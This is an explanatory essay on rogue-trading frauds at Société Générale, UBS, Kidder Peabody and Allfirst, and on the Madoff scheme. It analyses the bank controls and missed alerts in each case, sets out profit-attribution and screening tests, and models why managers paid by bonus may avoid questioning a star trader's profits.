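Information about the deposits that Kerviel's futures required went to the wrong manager. From April 2007 his main account was responsible for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division had to place with its Frankfurt broker, and as much as 60% in early November. A monthly spreadsheet showed the cost of funding each account's deposits, but the bank sent it only to the head of trading, who was five levels above Kerviel and too senior to study the detail. The desk manager and the head of Delta One, who might have recognised the figure as absurd, did not receive the spreadsheet.

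In November, Eurex, the derivatives exchange where Kerviel traded, asked the bank about his strategy, including a purchase of 6,000 DAX futures within two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The bank's compliance department collected Kerviel's explanations and passed them to his desk manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The exchange weakened its inquiry by mistaking the direction of his positions and never taking up the bank's offer of a conference call.

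After Kerviel breached a limit in October, the risk department emailed a list of his unhedged overnight positions, including €16 million in Deutsche Bank shares and €6 million in the Finnish energy company Fortum. Kerviel replied to confirm the breach, copying in the desk manager and the head of Delta One. This gave both managers more definite, written evidence that he was holding directional positions overnight, although these were tiny compared with the ones he was hiding.

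Kerviel's hidden trading generated brokerage costs that he could not cancel. They came to 28% of the annual earnings of his main account, and most of the money went to Fimat, a brokerage subsidiary of Société Générale. Fimat noticed that one of its desks was suddenly earning much more and, unlike Kerviel's own managers, treated the increase as a reason to investigate. It opened an internal investigation in November. The investigators suggested talking to Société Générale about the increase in orders. Fimat's management thought it was too early because the investigation was unfinished, and it was still unfinished when the fraud came to light.

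Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays came up in February and November 2007 and in two annual appraisals. Banks want traders to take leave partly because a colleague then has to run their positions and may find something odd. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the head of Delta One accepted this explanation. It would have been awkward to challenge, but a manager could have sympathised and still required him to take leave.

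### Seventy-five alerts, or 74

Accounts of the case differ slightly on how many alerts the bank's controls produced. The table in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (February 2008) adds up to 75, while the final report in May gives 74. Between the two reports, the inspectors dropped some entries and added others, such as the limit breach of October 2007. The final list has 39 alerts with a direct link to the fraud, 25 with an indirect link, and 10 for which the inspectors could establish no link.

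Both totals count alerts, which the inspectors defined as email exchanges in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's transactions. Many of these exchanges never reached his superiors, so neither total shows how many warnings managers ignored. For example, in June 2007 accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of its subsidiary. They asked the operations division, which said somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. The accountants did not tell their superiors, and the procedures did not require them to. One alert came from Kerviel himself, who wrote to operations in December 2007 to ask why his commissions were so high.

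Risk officers raised 25 of the 74 alerts. They told Kerviel and his immediate superiors when he exceeded a limit, and they made sure the figure returned to normal. But they attributed the anomalies to recurring problems in recording trades. A trader who cancels each fictitious trade as soon as someone asks about it can make a fraud look like a series of promptly corrected clerical mistakes.

### The profit that nobody was meant to see

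Kerviel's managers saw a profit figure he chose to show them, equal to about 3% of the €1.5 billion profit he concealed. If they had seen the whole sum, they could hardly have credited it to a good turbo trader.

The reports for one of his main portfolios showed gains of €0.6 million in January 2007, €1.0 million in February and €1.4 million in March, which a manager would have read as modest, steady progress. When the bank's inspectors took out the fictitious trades, they found that the portfolio had lost €15.7 million in January, gained €45 million in February and lost €27.8 million in March.

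Kerviel's concealment is a fair defence for missing the full scale of what he was doing, but not for failing to ask about the profit he did report, which the inspectors thought should have alerted his superiors. He seems to have wanted to report as large a profit as he could get away with. The inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money, and thought the hidden trading helped him chiefly by raising his official earnings and so his likely bonus. The bank then granted him half of the €600,000 bonus he had asked for. So his managers looked at his results closely enough to set his bonus, but did not find out how he had earned them.

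### Did Kerviel's superiors know?

Société Générale's inspectors concluded that none of Kerviel's superiors or colleagues knew how he hid his positions or how large they were, though they found signs that an operations assistant assigned to him might have known. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with the value of Kerviel's position in the subject line, €1,464,129,513, which was within about €23 million of the profit the inspectors later calculated. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

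The bank's inquiry had other gaps. Kerviel's first manager had left the bank, so the inspectors could not interview him about the bets he had tolerated. For 2005 to 2008, they searched only the emails and telephone recordings from the people and periods they thought most important. The bank was also investigating itself while a criminal case was under way, and it stood to lose a great deal if its managers turned out to have approved the trading.

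Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and ignored it as long as he made money. Much of the bank's own evidence supports part of this claim. His first manager discussed intraday bets with him by email, and two later managers received the list of overnight positions in October 2007. This evidence indicates that they knew he took directional risk outside his job. But his claim also requires that they knew about positions of €30 billion, and there is much less evidence for that. The best argument against his claim is that he worked hard to hide his gains as well as his risks. A manager who secretly approved of the trading would have had little reason to let €1.5 billion be left out of the results on which his own standing depended. This argument is not quite conclusive, because declaring so much money would have exposed the positions to everyone else in the bank. The seven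 emails that Kerviel forged are weaker evidence, because he would have needed to deceive the control functions whether or not his managers knew.

The courts ruled on the dispute several times, though not always on the same question. In October 2010 the Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into the bank's computers. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the entire €4.9 billion. The Paris court of appeal upheld the conviction and the damages in October 2012. Neither court accepted that the bank had knowingly let him trade in this way, which would have been a defence to the charge of breach of trust.

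The damages raised the separate question of how far the bank had caused its own loss. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld Kerviel's conviction and prison sentence but annulled the damages, because the appeal judges had made him pay for the entire loss despite recognising faults on the bank's part. In September 2016 the Versailles court of appeal cut the damages to €1 million, having decided that the bank's own failings played a major part in the size of the loss. This ruling is consistent with the earlier convictions, because a bank can be badly at fault for failing to look and still not know what it would have found.

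In June 2016 a Paris employment tribunal went further in Kerviel's favour. It ruled that Société Générale had dismissed him without proper cause, because the bank had known about his fictitious trades well before it acted, and awarded him more than €450,000. The Paris court of appeal reversed that decision in December 2018. The finding that the bank contributed heavily to its own loss still stands, but there is no longer any ruling that his superiors knew of the fictitious trading.

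### The UBS desk that outgrew its limits

UBS could have learned from all of this. Kweku Adoboli's desk in London dealt in index futures and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. It could also trade with the bank's own money. According to a 2012 notice from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, the desk took in $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011, and $52 million by the second quarter. It is unclear from the notice whether the last figure covers three months or six, but either way the desk had earned more than five times its 2010 revenue by the middle of 2011.

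UBS had moved the desk into a new division in April 2011 and raised its risk limits, so its managers expected some increase in revenue. But revenue grew several times more than the limits did. The FSA found that the desk's line managers did not ask about the increase. Product Control, the finance team whose job was to understand and validate each desk's P&L, did not seek a detailed explanation either, or analyse the positions the desk held during the day, which would not have appeared in the end-of-day figures.

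The move had made supervision more distant. The desk's previous supervisor sat near the traders in London, while the new one worked in the United States. Between 23 June and 15 July the desk broke its risk limits four times. On one occasion the new supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit, told the traders that they needed permission from him or the head of the division to exceed the limits, and informed his own superior. He treated the breach as a matter of permission and did not ask what kind of trade had produced so much money. On another occasion Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission. Nobody took any specific action on the other two. The FSA concluded that, because nobody disciplined the desk, those in charge were doing nothing to discourage risk-taking.

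In August the supervisor learned of "breaks", the bank's term for items that do not match between two sets of records. Some came from real futures trades that the desk had booked late. He told operations that he had spoken to Adoboli, who would deal with them that day, and asked for no further explanation. Eleven days later he heard of more breaks, on internal futures trades that had no second party. Adoboli said that he was building a position for an ETF provider and had been too busy to book the trades correctly. His managers told him in writing that his poor bookkeeping was unacceptable, but they did not establish whether the ETF trades existed.

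### Controllers who helped the traders

UBS's operations division was supposed to confirm trades and reconcile records, but the FSA found that its staff saw their job as helping the traders. They tried to clear breaks quickly and accepted the traders' explanations without asking whether they were correct. Some of the staff closest to the desk hoped for jobs in the front office, which may have made them less willing to annoy it. As at Société Générale, the unusual number of errors also made each one less worrying. Junior staff had come to expect many breaks from this desk, so a new one did not seem worth reporting.

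Product Control's failure cost more. Product Control could "suspend" part of a desk's P&L, adjusting the reported figure while someone corrected a booking error or waited for a late price. In August 2011 Adoboli asked for suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about thirty times the second-quarter revenue figure that no one had questioned. The junior controller who handled his requests did not challenge them adequately or take them to a superior. Until 18 August the daily report did not show suspensions separately, so managers who read only that report would not have seen them.

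More senior people did discuss one of the discrepancies, a gap of 209 million Swiss francs on the desk that the month-end check for July had found. Senior staff in the division learned of it on 19 August, and five days later the bank formally asked Adoboli to explain it. A finance committee on operational risk then decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the discrepancy on 31 August. Two weeks later UBS discovered that he had lost $2.3 billion.

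The FSA's account rests largely on an independent investigation that UBS commissioned at the request of the FSA and the Swiss regulator. UBS settled early and received a 30% discount on its fine, so unlike Jett, it never contested the findings against it. In 2012 a jury convicted Adoboli on two counts of fraud and acquitted him on four of false accounting, and he received seven years in prison. Neither the settlement nor the verdict determined whether any particular manager at UBS knew of his trading.

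### What UBS learned from Kerviel

UBS had considered the danger of rogue trading. In March 2008, two months after Société Générale discovered Kerviel's positions, the FSA sent firms a newsletter on measures they should consider against rogue traders. That July, UBS's operational risk staff completed a detailed review of the bank's exposure to a large loss from unauthorised trading. They accepted that nobody could prevent such trading altogether, but found no evidence of weaknesses that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over an extended period.

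The review found that reports of cancelled and amended trades were an ineffective way to spot abnormal patterns, that front-office supervisors lacked good information about their traders' activity, and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. It also suggested examining the ETF business separately because that business was unusually complex. All of this turned out to be relevant to Adoboli, and the FSA was satisfied at the time with what UBS proposed to do about it.

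UBS followed up in December 2010 and decided that it had dealt with each point. It had introduced the Supervisory Control Portal to give supervisors alerts and reports on trading. It had used communication and training to address the reluctance to challenge traders. It no longer thought the ETF examination necessary, because a recent internal audit had included the desk.

The new system did not work as intended on Adoboli's desk. After the desk changed divisions in April 2011, the report on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades kept going to the desk's former supervisor. The equivalent report for futures, in which Adoboli made most of his losses, did not work until 26 August 2011, and from then on the system sent it only to the traders themselves. Operations staff could also have flagged suspicious items for the supervisor by hand, but they appear never to have done so.

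The decision about the ETF business was probably the more serious mistake. The independent investigation later found that unauthorised trading on the desk, and the tricks used to conceal it, went back to December 2008. A special examination in 2009 or 2010 might have missed them because the amounts were much smaller then, but by not holding one the bank gave up its best chance of catching the problem early.

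UBS's list of weaknesses also left out whether a desk's profits made sense, covering only reports, information and the habit of challenge. Yet in May 2008, two months before UBS finished its review, Société Générale's inspectors had reported that the size of Kerviel's earnings should have alerted his superiors. When they searched the rest of the bank for similar frauds, they used abnormal growth in results as one of their criteria and examined 315 people. UBS could easily have applied the same test to its own desks, and in 2011 it would have flagged Adoboli's.

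Société Générale was itself slow to draw this lesson. The plans it announced in February 2008 covered biometric computer access, stronger controls and alert procedures, and a better organised defence against operational risk. The inspectors had not yet judged Kerviel's managers, because the criminal investigation had kept them from interviewing everyone involved. A bank can change its software and procedures more easily than it can tell managers that they must be able to explain good results, and it can start changing them before anyone has decided who was to blame.

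UBS's internal auditors came close to finding the trouble in July 2011, when they reported a significant problem with the trading data behind the portal's alerts and with the portal's filters for late, cancelled and amended trades. They rated the problem as needing action from senior leaders and set a deadline of 31 December.

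## When is a profit too large or too steady to take on trust?

UBS's auditors tested the data behind an alert system, but nobody at the bank tested whether Kweku Adoboli's desk could have earned the profits it reported. That test requires a list of trades, the desk's risk limits and a rough idea of what the authorised business usually earns. The most thorough version of this test is profit attribution.

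### How profit attribution works

Suppose a government bond desk reports a gain of $900,000 for one day. The finance staff could attribute it in five steps.

1. Take the bonds the desk held at the previous close and work out what the day's market moves did to their value. If they gain $20,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that interest rates fall, and rates fell by two hundredths, the desk made $40,000.
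2. Add the interest the bonds earned overnight and subtract the cost of financing them. Say this leaves $10,000.
3. Compare the price of each new trade with the market price at the close. If the desk traded $300 million with clients at an average margin of $200 per $1 million, it made $60,000.
4. Include fees, corrections to earlier trades and any adjustments that staff entered by hand. Say these cost $5,000.
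5. Subtract the total, $105,000, from the reported profit. The remaining $795,000 is the residual.

A small residual is normal because the first step is an approximation, but a residual of $795,000 means that either the calculation left out something the desk holds or the reported profit is wrong.

But a small residual does not prove that a profit is real. Joseph Jett's false gains at Kidder would have counted as profit from new trades, because the firm's program recorded them as soon as he entered an exchange. So someone also has to check whether each source could have produced that much. The SEC's 1998 decision attributes about $198.2 million of profit in 1993 to Jett's exchanges with the Federal Reserve, which should have contributed nothing. His losses elsewhere reduced the reported profit to $150.7 million. Kidder's month-end list of unsettled trades did not show the profit on the exchanges.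 After Kidder dismissed Jett, General Electric's auditors used a version that did.

Société Générale's inspectors used BACARDI, the bank's profit-attribution program, to analyse the main portfolio that Jérôme Kerviel used for his client business in turbo warrants. This is how the portfolio made its money in early 2007, in millions of euros.

| Source | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
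| Futures on the DAX share index | −15.3 | +42.4 | −29.9 |
| Forward contracts on the DAX | +16.5 | −21.7 | +6.1 |
| Shares in Solarworld | 0 | −22.6 | +22.6 |
| Turbo warrants | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Cash transfers and manual adjustments | −0.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Financing, fees and other items | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

If the futures had hedged the warrants, gains on one would have roughly cancelled losses on the other. But in January the futures lost €15.3 million while the warrants made €0.1 million. The forward contracts, nearly all of them fictitious, made up the difference. Even a manager who did not suspect fraud could have asked why a turbo portfolio was losing so much on futures. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that client business could not explain these earnings.

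The breakdown has to be detailed, because large gains and losses can cancel out. Another of Kerviel's portfolios ended 2007 with a gain of €3.9 million, which combined a €39.3 million gain from his hidden futures trading with a loss of about €36 million on shares.

Falkenstein (2003), in *Lessons From The Kidder-Jett Debacle of 1994*, guessed that no more than half of managers know how much of their revenue comes from an established business, from payment for bearing risk, or from skill. He offered no data, but the categories are useful for attributing revenue because each suggests a different limit on how much a desk can earn.

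### How much arbitrage would Jett have needed?

A manager can make a cruder check in a few minutes by dividing the profit by the usual margin to see how much business the desk must have done. The SEC judge thought a margin of about $2,000 per $1 million was not unusual. At that margin, Jett's 1993 profit of $150.7 million implies about $75 billion of arbitrage in a year, or $300 million every trading day.

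The closest available figure for the size of the market is from a few years later. The Bureau of the Public Debt's *Public Debt Announces Activity for Securities in the Strips Program* (1997) reports that $227 billion was held in stripped form in March 1997. That month, the whole market reassembled $8.3 billion of strips into bonds. Jett would have needed $6.3 billion a month, about three-quarters of that amount, although Kidder was only one of roughly 40 primary dealers, the firms that dealt directly with the Federal Reserve.

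This calculation is unfair to Jett in one respect, because he told Kidder's risk manager that only a third of his profit came from arbitrage. On that account he needed about $25 billion of arbitrage a year, or a quarter of the market's activity at the 1997 rate, which would have been a lot for one dealer but not impossible. The other $100 million would have had to come from client business and from bets on gaps between maturities and interest rates. But the judge found virtually no gap between buying and selling prices in the government securities market, so client business would have needed enormous volumes too.

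The margin is also uncertain. The judge described a common opportunity, not an average one, and arbitrage can involve splitting bonds as well as reassembling them. Doubling the margin to $4,000 would halve the required volume. These uncertainties are too large for the calculation to prove fraud, but it does give a manager good reason to ask for a list of the arbitrage trades.

It would have been a mistake to judge Jett's profit against the trading volume on Kidder's books. Falkenstein puts Jett's volume for 1993 at $1,567 billion, which would make his profit less than $100 per $1 million and seem modest. He gives no source for this figure, and he overstates Edward Cerullo's bonus that year by $4.6 million. But even an accurate total would have misled a manager, because most of it would have been exchanges with the Federal Reserve. The growth in volume was more informative. Volume rose almost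 sixfold in a year by Falkenstein's figures, and he advises managers to re-examine a business whenever its volume grows dramatically.

### How much could turbos have earned Kerviel?

The same calculation is more conclusive for Kerviel because he attributed all €25 million of his declared proprietary profit to one strategy, turbo arbitrage. At its 0.6% margin, he would have needed about €4.2 billion of futures hedges, more than four times the €916 million that he and a colleague traded together.

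Société Générale's inspectors credited about €3.1 million of the strategy's €5.5 million to Kerviel and €2.3 million to his colleague. The main uncertainty is the price at which the desk closed its hedges, since the inspectors could not match every futures trade to a warrant. They calculated worst, medium and best cases, then averaged the best and medium and left out the worst, so their estimate probably errs in Kerviel's favour. Even if he had earned all €5.5 million, nearly €20 million would remain unexplained.

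The inspectors thought it very unlikely, "even impossible", that Kerviel's intraday bets had earned the remaining €22 million.

Kerviel's profit was implausible only for the strategy he said had produced it. Comparing him with other traders would have revealed much less, because 22 of the 143 traders in his division made more than €20 million on the bank's own account, and six made more than €35 million.

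### Could the UBS desk have earned its revenue within its limits?

A manager can compare the profit of a desk that trades the bank's own money with the risk the desk is allowed to take. After Adoboli's desk changed divisions in April 2011, UBS let it hold a net position of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. A net position of $100 million gains or loses about as much as $100 million of unhedged shares.

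The FSA's figure of $52 million for the desk's revenue could cover the second quarter of 2011 alone or the year to date. If it covers only the quarter, the desk averaged about $0.83 million a day over roughly 63 trading days. If it covers the year to date, the desk made $31 million in the quarter.

| Meaning of $52m | Second-quarter revenue | Revenue per day | Share of overnight limit | Share of intraday limit |
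|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter alone | $52m | $0.83m | 1.65% | 0.83% |
| Year to date | $31m | $0.49m | 0.98% | 0.49% |

Suppose that share indices moved by an average of 0.8% a day, up or down, a reasonable figure for ordinary markets. A trader who used the full $100 million every day and always guessed the direction right would have made about $50 million in the quarter. If the desk made all its money this way, even perfect foresight would not have produced $52 million. To make $31 million, the trader would have had to be right on about four days in five. Holding $50 million overnight with perfect foresight would have earned only about $25 million, less than either profit figure.

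This check is less conclusive than the one for Kerviel, because a trader can go in and out of the market several times a day and client business can make money without much net risk. But the FSA recorded a significant rise in the desk's proprietary profit, which client business cannot explain. UBS should therefore have asked for an explanation on either reading, although an honest one is easier to imagine on the second.

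### When steadiness is suspicious

A profit of ordinary size can also be suspicious if it hardly varies. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which the American economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of returns

The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average. If shares return 9% a year on average, cash pays 4% and the standard deviation is 15%, the ratio is 0.33. A fund with the same average return and a standard deviation of 2.5% has a ratio of 2. Investors generally prefer a higher ratio, but a very high one requires an explanation of how the fund avoids risk.

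One legitimate explanation for a very steady profit is that the business makes a huge number of small, independent trades. With 100 times as many trades, the expected profit is 100 times as large but the typical fluctuation is only 10 times as large, so the ratio of profit to fluctuation is 10 times as high. Virtu, an electronic trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on just one day out of 1,238, which is plausible given how many trades it made each day.

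Bernard Madoff had no such explanation. A New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, he ran a huge Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with other clients' deposits, until he confessed in December 2008. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies, along with options that would pay out if the market fell. He said he helped pay for these by selling other options, which meant giving up any gains above a certain level. This strategy limits both losses and gains, but between those limits the portfolio still moves with the market. He also claimed to enter the market only a few times a year, so he could not have relied on large numbers of independent trades.

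In a 2009 paper, Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle analysed Fairfield Sentry, a fund that placed its clients' money with Madoff. The fund's reported returns averaged a little over 10% a year with a standard deviation of about 2.5%, giving a Sharpe ratio of roughly 2.5. When they simulated the strategy Madoff described, they could not produce a record nearly as good.

Harry Markopolos, a former portfolio manager who had tried to reproduce the strategy for his employer, had raised the problem much earlier. In a 2005 submission to the SEC, he counted seven losing months in Fairfield Sentry's 14-and-a-half-year record, or about one in 25. If the fund's monthly returns had followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, about one in nine would have been a loss. Protection against falls could account for some of the difference, but Madoff would have had to pay for it. Markopolos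 also argued that Madoff would have needed more index options than existed.

Markopolos considered two explanations for the returns. Madoff might have been trading illegally on knowledge of his brokerage customers' orders, in which case the profits could have been real, but Markopolos thought a Ponzi scheme much more likely. The returns alone could not show which explanation was right. A record of Madoff's actual trades could have, but the SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's staff had never verified his trading with an independent third party.

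In a 2009 study of the hedge fund industry in the *Journal of Finance*, Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found far more small monthly gains than small losses, with an abrupt break at zero. The break disappeared in the months before an audit and among funds that held easily traded assets. Skill is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the pattern suggests that some managers were reporting small losses as gains when prices left room for judgement. In a 2012 paper, they tested whether odd return patterns were related to fraud and found more of them among funds that had faced legal or regulatory charges. Such patterns can also have innocent causes. For instance, a fund whose assets seldom trade may report smooth returns because it has few fresh prices to use.

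### A good record without any skill

Even a long record of good returns can be weak evidence of skill. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, showed that it is very hard to design performance pay that rewards skilled managers and screens out unskilled ones. An earlier paper of theirs, *The Hedge Fund Game*, explained how a manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one's returns. It credited the financial economist Andrew Lo with one of the first descriptions of such a scheme, in 2001.

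Suppose a manager has $100 million and wants to report a 10% gain. He finds an event with a one in 11 chance of happening during the year, such as a sharp fall in the market. For $10 million, he sells a promise to pay $110 million if it happens. That is a fair price, because one eleventh of $110 million is $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million. He reports a 10% gain unless the event happens, in which case the fund loses everything. Ignoring interest and fees, his investors gain nothing on average.

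The fund survives each year with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, and survives five years with probability (1/1.1)⁵, or about 62%. So if 1,000 managers with no skill did this, about 620 would make exactly 10% a year for five years. Their records would be perfectly steady, because the only large movement is the one that ends the fund. After five years, a surviving manager who takes a fifth of each year's gain would have collected five performance fees.

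A reliably skilled manager would almost certainly produce the same five-year record, so seeing it should raise the odds that a manager is skilled by a factor of only about 1.6 (1 divided by 0.62). If one manager in ten had skill and the rest were imitators, a manager with a perfect five-year record would have about a 15% chance of being skilled. Imitation is possible, but nobody knows how many managers are imitators, and most unskilled managers probably do not gamble so cleverly.

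Bonuses can reward a fund manager who imitates skill with a hidden gamble, because the results look best until the loss arrives. Foster and Young concluded that postponing bonuses or clawing them back would not eliminate the problem unless fund managers' positions and strategies were also transparent. Hedge fund investors often cannot see what the fund holds, and the fund may have a good commercial reason for secrecy. But a bank can see its own traders' positions, so a bank manager who relies on a trader's track record gives up the information that best distinguishes skill from a hidden gamble.

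### How often would a warning be right?

All three bank calculations above have the advantage of hindsight, since knowing where the fraud was makes it easy to select the right margin, limit or portfolio. A manager at the time would have seen many unusual profits, most of them probably honest.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 traders, two of whom are rogues. It has a test that flags 90% of rogues and 5% of honest traders.

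| | Traders | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 2 | 1.8 |
| Honest | 998 | 49.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51.7 |

Only 1.8 of the 51.7 flagged traders, or about 3.5%, are rogues. The test is quite good, but rogues are so rare that almost everyone it flags is honest. After a scandal, people tend to notice that the rogue failed the test and forget the 50 or so honest traders who would have failed it too. Société Générale's inspectors examined 315 people after the Kerviel affair without finding a second such fraud, which gives some idea of how common false alarms can be.

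A bank that treated every flag as an accusation would therefore be wrong about 96% of the time, and it would soon lose good traders. But a flag raises the chance that a trader is a rogue from one in 500 to about one in 29. That justifies asking all 52 people for an explanation, provided the questions are routine. Most of them should be able to point to a client, a market move or a list of trades.

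A second test can then reduce the number of suspects. If the bank checked whether cash movements fit each flagged trader's stated business, and this test had the same error rates, about 1.6 rogues and 2.5 honest traders would fail both, so a trader who failed both would have about a 39% chance of being a rogue. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Asking the trader twice would not meet that condition, but a cash check by someone outside the desk might come close.

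A bank can also limit the effect of hindsight by setting the test in advance. It could, for example, require a full attribution whenever a desk makes more than twice its target. Jett's reported profit for 1992 was nearly three times his target, so this rule would have triggered a review before he became head of the government desk. It would also have flagged some honest desks in good years, and their managers would have had to spend time explaining where the money came from.

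### Allfirst and the ordinary profit

A test for unusually high profits misses a trader who is careful to report ordinary ones. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, reported modest profits and was not considered a star. In February 2002 Allied Irish disclosed that he had concealed losses, which it eventually put at $691 million. The losses went back to 1997, but most arose in 2000 and 2001. Rusnak hid them by entering fictitious options that appeared to offset his losing positions.

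Comparing Rusnak's profit with other traders' profits would have revealed little, and a high Sharpe ratio would not have alerted the bank if it looked only at traders with large gains. Comparing his profit with the resources he used would have been more helpful, because a trader who claims to exploit small price differences at low risk should not need more and more funding to earn an unexceptional profit. In early 2002, Allfirst's treasurer became concerned about how much Rusnak was trading and how much of the bank's balance sheet he was using. At about the same time, a back-office supervisor noticed that some of his options had no confirmations. When staff telephoned the Asian banks that had supposedly traded them, the banks had no record of the deals.

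## What does a manager gain or lose by asking questions?

The telephone calls that exposed John Rusnak's false options cost Allfirst almost nothing, but a manager who shares in a trader's profit can lose much more by questioning it. He loses his share if the profit is false, and if it is real, he may have offended someone he cannot easily replace. Even a manager who has no part in any fraud can therefore be better off not knowing whether the profit is real.

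### Why a bonus resembles an option

A trader's bonus resembles a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. If the market price rises above that level, the holder gains the difference. If it falls, he lets the option lapse and loses only what he paid for it. Similarly, the bonus grows with the trader's profit, but in a bad year it stops at zero, and he does not pay the bank a share of the loss.

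Suppose a strategy gains $10 million with a probability of 95% and loses $250 million with a probability of 5%.

| | 95% chance | 5% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, before bonuses | +$10m | −$250m | −$3m |
| Trader, who gets 10% of gains | +$1m | 0 | +$950,000 |
| Manager, who gets 2% of gains | +$200,000 | 0 | +$190,000 |

The bank should refuse this strategy, but the trader and his manager both stand to gain from it. If the trader also had to pay 10% of any loss, he would expect to lose $300,000 and would not use the strategy.

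Like options, bonuses become more valuable when results swing more widely. If the strategy gained $20 million or lost $440 million, with the same probabilities, the bank would still lose $3 million on average, but the trader's expected bonus would double to $1.9 million and the manager's to $380,000. The danger could also stay hidden for years, since there is a 77% chance of five good years in a row.

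Bonuses make up an unusually large part of pay in banking. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* that top executives below the chief executive at large American banks received cash bonuses averaging 3.2 times their salaries in 2006, compared with 1.1 times at companies outside finance. They noted that a bonus that cannot go below zero may encourage executives to take risks that harm shareholders or endanger the bank.

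Traders can lose their jobs and even go to prison, so it is a simplification to say they lose nothing. In the example, the strategy would stop being attractive to the trader if the big loss cost him $19 million personally, and to the manager if it cost him $3.8 million. But the penalty may come late. According to the SEC's *Orlando Joseph Jett*, in September 2007 a federal court entered a judgment enforcing the order that Joseph Jett repay his gains, more than 13 years after Kidder dismissed him.

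### When does silence pay?

The manager's decision can be written as a simple sum. The values below are invented, and nobody has measured them for real managers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the profit is false | 5% |
| B | Manager's bonus from the profit | $1m |
| c | Cost of asking, in time and goodwill | $50,000 |
| r | Chance that an honest star takes offence and leaves | 10% |
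| q | Chance that a fraud surfaces while the manager is still answerable for it | 30% |
| L | What the manager loses if it does | $5m |

Assume for now that asking always reveals the truth. A manager who stays silent collects B and runs a risk worth pqL. A manager who asks pays c, and he keeps the bonus only if the profit is real and the star stays, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − r). Silence therefore pays when

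c + (1 − p)rB + pB > pqL

The left side is the cost of asking: the effort it takes, the chance of driving away an honest star, and the chance of discovering that there should be no bonus. In the example these come to $50,000, $95,000 and $50,000, or $195,000 in all. The right side, the loss the manager expects to avoid by asking, is only $75,000. He would need to have $13 million at stake for asking to pay.

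Almost half the cost of asking comes from the risk of losing an honest star, which is a good reason to make such questions routine. If everyone with a large profit had to answer them, asking might cost the manager only $10,000, and the chance of offending a star might fall to 1%. The left side would then be $69,500, and the manager would gain slightly by asking.

The manager's suspicion matters even more. This is how much he must stand to lose before asking is worthwhile, with the other values as in the first example.

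| Chance that the profit is false | Loss at which asking starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | $53m |
| 5% | $13m |
| 25% | $5m |
| 50% | $4m |
| 100% | $3.5m |

A manager with $5 million to lose would stay silent until he thought there was a one in four chance that the profit was false. In the earlier screening example, he would ignore a trader who failed one test (a 3.5% chance of being a rogue) and act on one who failed both (39%).

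In the bottom row, the manager is sure that the profit is false, but he is still better off financially saying nothing if he has less than $3.5 million to lose. The same incentives can therefore lead one manager to avoid finding out and another to consent knowingly, so evidence about pay cannot show which of these a manager did.

### The bank's side of the question

If the manager's $1 million is 2% of the profit, the trader has reported $50 million. The bank keeps $44 million after paying the trader 10% and the manager 2%. Suppose asking carries the same 10% risk of driving away an honest trader, and losing him would cost the bank one year of this profit. Asking would then cost the bank about $4.2 million on average.

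Suppose also that a false profit would eventually cost the bank $250 million unless someone caught it early. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $12.5 million. The bank should therefore ask questions, because it stands to save about three times what it risks, but its manager is better off keeping quiet. One reason for the difference is that the bank bears the loss whenever the fraud surfaces, while the manager suffers only if he is still answerable at the time.

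How much the bank gains by asking depends on how hard the star is to replace. If losing him cost three years of profit instead of one, the bank would gain almost nothing. Senior executives may therefore have a commercial reason of their own to leave a star alone. But $250 million is small compared with the losses at Société Générale and UBS, and a firm can lose its independence as well as money. General Electric had to put $200 million of capital into Kidder after the Jett affair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Files Fraud Charges Against Jett, Two Former Bosses*. By December 1994 it had sold most of Kidder's assets to a rival, PaineWebber, for $670 million.

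### How bonuses passed up the line

Witnesses told the SEC's judge that traders watch their profit and loss closely because their pay largely depends on it. Nobody at Kidder had a similar reason to reduce the figure. Exchanges dated in the future needed an accounting adjustment to remove profit the firm had not yet earned. A trader who asked for the adjustment would cut his own results, and no written policy required him to ask. David Bernstein, the assistant who questioned Jett in 1993, wavered at the hearing over whether the trader should have come forward or the accountants should have noticed.

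Jett's profits also helped to pay his superiors. Edward Cerullo, the head of the division, received a $15.4 million bonus for 1993. If the bonus had been proportional to the division's profit, Jett's desk would have accounted for about $4.2 million of it. This is a rough estimate, because the judge did not say how closely the bonus was linked to profit. Falkenstein wrote that Cerullo earned his bonus "primarily" for overseeing Jett, but cited nothing to support this.

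If the calculation uses a bonus of $4.2 million and the other values stay the same, Cerullo would have needed about $44 million at risk for asking questions to make financial sense, nearly three times his whole bonus for 1993. If he had estimated the chance of a false profit at 25% instead of 5%, he would have needed about $19 million at risk.

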